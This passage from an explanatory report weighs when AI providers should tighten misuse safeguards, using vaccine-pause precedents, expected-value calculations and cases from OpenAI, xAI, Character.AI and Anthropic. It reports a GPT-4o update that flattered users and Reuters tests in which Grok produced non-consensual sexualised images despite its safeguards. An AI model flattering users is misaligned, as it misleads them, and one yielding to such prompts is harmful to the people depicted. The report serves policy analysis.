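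A fake nude image that has spread online is irreversible in a different way. The victim may suffer for years, but the provider can still change its safeguard next month, so the image creates no quasi-option value. The provider has to include all of the victim's suffering in the cost of each harmful use, not only the suffering from the month it is measuring. If that full cost were more than $4,000 instead of $1,000, even rare misuse would cost more than the $400,000 safeguard, and the provider should tighten permanently.

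### Two vaccines that officials paused after a few reports

US health officials have twice paused a vaccine after a small number of reports. Both times they used the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System described in the first section, and later studies measured the harm more accurately.

| | RotaShield, 1999 | Johnson & Johnson, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected harm | Bowel obstruction in infants | Blood clots with low platelets |
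| Reports when the pause began | 15 | 6 |
| Doses given by then | About 1.5 million | More than 6.8 million |
| What happened next | Withdrawal after three months | Use resumed after ten days, with a warning |
| Later estimate of the risk | 1 or 2 extra cases per 10,000 infants | 3 to 4 reported cases per million doses |

The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By July 1999, there were 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another, in vaccinated infants. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared these with the number expected by coincidence. Before the vaccine, 51 infants per 100,000 went to hospital with the condition each year. One week after each of 1.5 million doses adds up to about 29,000 years, so 14 to 16 cases would be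 expected in those weeks even if the vaccine had no effect. Only 12 of the 15 reported cases began within a week of a dose.

The count alone therefore showed no excess. But CDC knew that doctors and parents don't report every case, so the true number could have been much higher. The timing was also suspicious, because most cases followed the first dose and began within days. Two other sources also suggested a higher risk. Among patients of a health provider in northern California, recently vaccinated infants had 5.7 times the usual risk, but there were so few cases that the 95% interval was 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was 292 per 100,000 infant-years.

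CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November. It expected more data within months, and a short delay would do little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. CDC's 2004 retrospective, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, reports that later studies found vaccinated infants had 30 to 37 times the risk of intussusception of unvaccinated infants three to seven days after the first dose. By the end of 1999, the number of reports had grown from 15 to 112, mostly about infants vaccinated before the pause. CDC could keep learning during the pause by studying these infants, much as an AI provider can study stored conversations.

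The permanent withdrawal is harder to assess. Rotavirus caused more than 50,000 hospital stays and 20 to 40 deaths a year in the United States, and trials had found that the vaccine prevented almost all of the hospital stays, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. With about 4 million births a year, that is roughly 125 hospital stays per 10,000 infants, compared with one or two extra bowel obstructions. The harms aren't equally serious, since 8 of the first 15 infants with an obstruction needed surgery. Another reason for the withdrawal, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, was that oral rehydration was thought to prevent most severe complications of rotavirus. CDC warned that the decision might not suit countries where the disease was more dangerous, and estimated that rotavirus killed about 600,000 young children a year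 worldwide.

Pausing the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine had a much greater downside because the pandemic was under way. The CDC and the US drug regulator, the FDA, recommended a pause on 13 April 2021 after six reports of blood clots, all in women aged 18 to 48 (CDC and FDA, 2021). One reason was to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

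MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, describe the evidence ten days later, when there were 15 confirmed cases in 7.98 million doses. Three of those 15 patients had died. They estimated that resuming vaccination for all adults, at half the earlier rate, would prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths over six months and lead to 26 clotting cases. The balance was much closer for women under 50. Every million doses given to them would prevent six COVID-19 deaths and cause seven clotting cases. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume use for all adults. Those who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

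The same model gives a rough estimate of the harm from the pause. At the earlier rate of vaccination, people would have received about 1.1 million doses in those ten days. If nobody had made up for the missed doses, roughly 65 to 160 more people would have died of COVID-19, and the pause would have prevented about three clotting cases. The number of extra deaths was likely much lower, because many people probably got the vaccine later or chose another one. The pause could also have damaged trust in vaccines, but *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, based on two large online surveys, concluded that it was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

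The warning about heparin may have achieved less than officials hoped. Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022) found in *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* that the share of clotting cases that were fatal didn't fall after the pause, and that none of the patients who died had received intravenous heparin for treatment.

The estimated risk also rose as more evidence arrived, from 0.9 reported cases per million doses when the pause began to 1.9 when it ended and 3.8 by the end of August 2021. Part of the first increase came from a broader definition, since 3 of the 15 cases involved clots outside the brain and the original six did not. By March 2022 there were 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, or 3.2 cases per million doses. NHPR's *FDA limits Johnson & Johnson's COVID vaccine to some people* (2022) put the total at more than 18.7 million doses by May, when the FDA restricted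 the vaccine mainly to adults who couldn't get or wouldn't accept another one. By then, other COVID-19 vaccines without this clotting risk were widely available, so restricting this one did far less harm than it would have in April 2021.

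## How have AI developers and regulators decided in practice?

AI developers mostly decide in private, whereas the US vaccine officials published their reasoning and had a known background rate to compare their reports with. Four of the developers' decisions are documented well enough to reconstruct at least partly: OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update, xAI's restrictions on image editing in Grok, Character.AI's limits on users under 18, and Anthropic's pause on releasing new models. OpenAI and Character.AI were mostly dealing with how a chatbot behaved, not with misuse, but they also had to choose between acting and waiting for more evidence.

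### OpenAI withdraws an update within days

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update described in the second section. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions late that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

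More reports would hardly have changed OpenAI's decision to revert GPT‑4o. The old version was still available, so going back was easy, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had little to lose by reverting, so it needed only modest evidence of a fault, and users had already posted plenty.

Before launching the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing model, a method called A/B testing. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions and later said this was the wrong call.

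Testing OpenAI's update on ten times as many users would probably have produced the same result with a smaller margin of error. People often like being flattered, so their approval was a biased measure of how well the model behaved. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it believes this made the flattery worse. A test for flattery would have been far more useful than more ratings, but the release process didn't include one. OpenAI has since promised to add such a test and to block launches based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good.

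### xAI restricts image editing in Grok

On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users of X then flooded Grok's public account with requests to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

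Because the images were public, outsiders could study them without waiting for complaints. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported on 5 January that, of the more than 20,000 images analysed, 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The UK regulator Ofcom contacted X the same day and set a deadline of 9 January, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

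On 8 January, X limited the Grok account's image creation to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and California had announced an investigation (AP, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, 2026).

X didn't need to wait for more reports, because it could have looked at the images itself. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and identified 101 sexualised images of children. At that rate, a random sample of about 600 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Three people could review 600 images in a day. Reviewers looking for sexualised images of children also don't have to judge consent from a picture, a problem that limits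 audits of edited photographs of adults.

Waiting also allowed a great deal of harm. The Center estimated that Grok produced more than 23,000 such images in those 11 days, or about 2,100 a day. Even if a fifth of the 101 had been mislabelled, the daily figure would still be about 1,700.

X seems not to have been looking for this problem. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under EU law mentioned Grok as a risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

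The first restrictions left large gaps. The morning after the announcement, AP found that free users could still edit images with a different button on X and through Grok's own website and app. Reuters reporters then tested Grok by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and asking for sexualised versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

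| Date of test | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts. The fall in Grok's share is weak evidence that xAI had improved the safeguard between the two tests, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. But the tests leave little doubt that the safeguard was failing. User reports would have revealed this slowly, because the person shown in an image made in a private app may never see it.

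The restrictions probably also made the remaining misuse harder to measure, because outsiders could sample what the public account posted but can't sample what people make privately. Problems also continued in public, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covers a June investigation.

### Character.AI stops open-ended chat for under-18s

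Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes the same day to stop under-18s from having sexual conversations with its chatbots.

A year later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower in steps. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company by then faced several lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven companies. It also reports that journalists had found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had had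 more than 3,000 conversations and had flirted with a reporter who said she was a child.

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Futurism points out that the announcement didn't mention the lawsuits. It's hard to know how much each factor influenced the decision, but the timing of the 2024 changes suggests that legal pressure mattered.

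Character.AI decided to ban under-18s from talking to its chatbots without knowing whether the chats were harmful overall. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said of long, open-ended chats, "We don't know whether they're good or bad", in an interview quoted in The Star's *Character.AI to ban children under 18 from talking to its chatbots* (2025). More user reports could have shown that some teenagers who used the chatbots were in distress, but not how the same teenagers would have fared without them. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar teenagers with and without access, which could take years.

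Acting early also had drawbacks. SiliconANGLE expected the company to lose about 10% of its 20 million users, although eSafety notes that teenagers could still use the service to make videos and stories. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the people suing the company, welcomed the decision but worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the characters.

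### Anthropic pauses new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the aim is to ensure that safety measures keep up with the pace of development.

Amodei also announced separately that training of the next model would be delayed from November to January. No specific incident prompted the training delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects during the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory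 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

More user reports can do little to inform the release pause, because people file few or none about a model the public can't use. Anthropic can study misuse of its earlier models and test the new filters directly. The chatbot provider in the worked example allows harm to continue while it waits, whereas a company that holds back a model prevents people from misusing it. The delay instead hurts those who would have used the model legitimately.

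These four decisions all made the news, so they are a skewed sample. Companies have little reason to publish accounts of routine decisions, such as adjusting a filter after a monthly count of spam reports, or reading 30 reports and deciding to do nothing. The number of reports may matter much more in those decisions than it did in these four.

### Regulators need more evidence and more time

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, a week after first contacting the company. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no finding for or against X. By then, Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. During the investigation, Ofcom discovered that some accounts without age verification could reach age-restricted pornography. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it.

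The process is slow partly because Ofcom can impose penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Before deciding, it must have reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, publish its provisional view and let X respond. A provider can change a safeguard on much weaker evidence because it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law. A provider that waits for a regulator's finding may wait most of a year or longer.

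Legislators can also make the decision for providers by banning a type of tool. An EU ban on AI tools that make nude images of real people took effect in the first week of December 2026, about 11 months after the surge in Grok images. Providers covered by the ban no longer have to work out how many reports would justify blocking such images. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are better than enforcing existing ones, and argues that X should already have assessed Grok under the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission has been investigating X since January.

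### Which incidents must companies report?

Some laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. The table draws on Mengesha and colleagues' account of these laws. Its EU deadlines come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, and its US dates and deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status |
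|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, for companies that signed the EU's code of practice | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
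| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Companies that signed the EU code must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. An Illinois law similar to New York's takes effect at the start of 2027.

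Few cases of ordinary misuse meet these definitions. The photo-editing provider's 30 reports of fake sexual images would almost certainly fall outside the two US laws in the table, because the harm is serious for each victim but not catastrophic in scale. Mengesha and colleagues consider the EU definition of a serious incident too narrow because it excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

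Other kinds of law apply to more cases of misuse. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take down illegal intimate images quickly once they know about them, so a single report can oblige a platform to remove an image, even if that report isn't enough to justify changing a safeguard. Since 2023, China has required generative AI providers to remove unlawful content and report both the incident and the user's misuse to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute describes this as a system for controlling information rather than addressing catastrophic risks, but it covers ordinary misuse more directly than the EU and US incident rules do.

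### Collecting data that the law requires

A company may have to gather data even if the data couldn't change its own decision. The EU AI Act and its code of practice require providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to monitor those systems and models after release. Signatories of the code must also follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the code specifies how companies should analyse what they collect.

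In the second section, a provider that put the probability of common misuse at only 5% before seeing any audit results had no reason to run a 2,000-conversation audit, because the audit was worth $13,000 but cost $20,000. If such a monitoring duty requires the provider to run the audit anyway, it has to spend the $20,000 either way, so it should use the results in deciding about the safeguard.

The duty may also be worthwhile for society when it isn't for the provider. EVSI for one company includes only the improvement in that company's decision. Suppose five companies have the same misuse problem, harm rate and 5% prior. One audit would then be worth $65,000 to them together, more than three times its cost, although none would pay for it alone. But the other four would benefit only if they saw the results. The EU rules don't require authorities to combine or publish incident reports, and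 the two US laws don't require public disclosure either.

### Severity triggers

No one appears to have published a calculation of the expected value of sample information for an AI misuse safeguard, although a company could have made one privately. The simplest alternative is a severity trigger, which requires staff to respond to even one confirmed case above a certain level of harm. The EU code uses severity to set reporting deadlines. Amodei has proposed a related rule under which governments would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety improves to match.

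Companies have published little about what prompts them to act. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI told the institute that its response plans include thresholds for escalating an incident and that it can quickly withdraw a model worldwide. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could do so within 12 hours and had a plan with a threshold for starting an emergency response.

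The table shows when severity alone is enough in the chatbot example. It changes only the cost of each harmful use, which was originally $1,000. The tighter safeguard still costs $400,000 a month.

| Cost of each harmful use | Cost of keeping the safeguard if misuse is rare | Cost of keeping it if misuse is common | Best choice now | Value of knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $30,000 | $300,000 | Keep | $0 |
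| $500 | $50,000 | $500,000 | Keep | $30,000 |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | Keep | $180,000 |
| $2,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | Tighten | $140,000 |
| $5,000 | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | Tighten | $0 |

When the severity of a harm is below $400 or above $4,000, the provider can decide from severity alone, because the same choice is best whether misuse is rare or common. Between those amounts, the best choice also depends on how often the harm happens. The upper limit is ten times the lower one because the provider's two possible harm rates differ by a factor of ten. If the rates differed by a factor of 100, the limits would too, and the provider could decide far fewer cases from severity alone.

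### Testing safeguards before release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked out another approach with outside researchers. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. The example concerns a hypothetical developer, which proceeds in four steps:

1. Testers play the part of attackers and measure how much effort it takes to get past each safeguard.
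2. The developer combines the results to estimate how much the safeguards together slow attackers down.
3. It puts this into an "uplift model", along with estimates of what the AI system could help attackers do and who might try, to calculate how much misuse would remain.
4. After release, it keeps updating the estimate, for example by paying people who find new ways past the safeguards, and responds if the risk rises above an agreed level.

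Suppose 2,000 people a month want to misuse the chatbot, and tests show that getting past its safeguards takes ten hours. If the provider estimates that 5% of them would persist that long and succeed once each, it should expect 100 harmful uses a month, which is the "rare" case. Then someone claims a reward for a method that takes one hour. If half the attackers would persist for an hour, the expected number rises to 1,000, the "common" case. The provider could respond before receiving a single user report. (These figures are invented.)

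This avoids reporting bias, but the provider still has to guess how many people would try and how long they would persist. Those guesses serve the same purpose as the reporting rate in the earlier calculations, and either could be just as far off. Testers also have to know what to look for, as OpenAI's launch of the GPT-4o update showed. AISI presents its example as one possible path and expects developers to adapt it.

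### Mandatory reports for severe events, voluntary ones for the rest

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a national reporting system in which reporting requirements depend on severity. AI developers would have to report a narrow set of very serious events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Ordinary users and companies that build on the models could voluntarily report less serious harms.

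Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring companies to report only a few kinds of harm. If companies had to report every harmful output, an agency could receive so many minor reports that it missed the serious ones, and some companies might do only the minimum needed to comply. The US drug regulator's Sentinel system also began with a few kinds of event and expanded later. Gailmard and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing what companies must report, because a fixed list would become outdated as AI changes. They would also send reports through existing channels where possible, so that the agency that already regulates medical devices would receive reports of faults in AI ones.

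If the agency put fake sexual images in the voluntary tier, it would probably hear about only a small and unrepresentative share of cases, as the reporting rates in the third section suggest. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from underreporting even when they offer liability protection to people who report. The agency could still use voluntary reports to spot new harms and add the worst of them to the mandatory list.

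The proposal covers what providers must report to the authorities, but each provider would still have to decide when to change its safeguards. A provider could comply fully, reporting every severe event on time, and still wait too long to act on them.

### Would a formal calculation improve these decisions?

There is a good case that severity rules are enough. Staff can apply them within minutes, and outsiders can later check whether they did. Nobody has to agree on how to value the harm done by a fake nude image. Some cases, once confirmed, should be enough to act on without any calculation. Once X knew that Grok was producing sexualised images of children, a better estimate of their number could hardly have justified leaving the feature alone.

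But much misuse is less severe than that, and many safeguards burden large numbers of legitimate users. A provider following a severity rule may know to investigate a small scam or a wave of insulting messages, but not how much to spend on it. In the table above, a provider that tightened its safeguard automatically at $2,000 per harmful use would make the best choice given what it knows now, but it would give up information worth as much as $140,000 a month, several times the cost of a reasonable audit.

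Without a rule or a calculation, a provider may change its safeguards in response to publicity. Character.AI made its changes after lawsuits and news stories, and news coverage is a poor guide to which harms are common. A provider that wrote down in advance what evidence would lead it to act would find it harder to put off a decision until there was a scandal, or to overreact when one came. To do even a rough calculation, it would have to ask whether the evidence it planned to collect could change its mind. OpenAI might then have noticed before its launch that users' approval couldn't show whether the model was flattering them.

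A company that calculates the expected value of sample information (EVSI) can choose inputs that suit it. It decides which harms to include and how much weight to give them, though they mostly fall on other people. X had a formal process for assessing risk, but the assessments left Grok out. An EVSI calculation with the same omission would have given checking Grok's images a value of zero.
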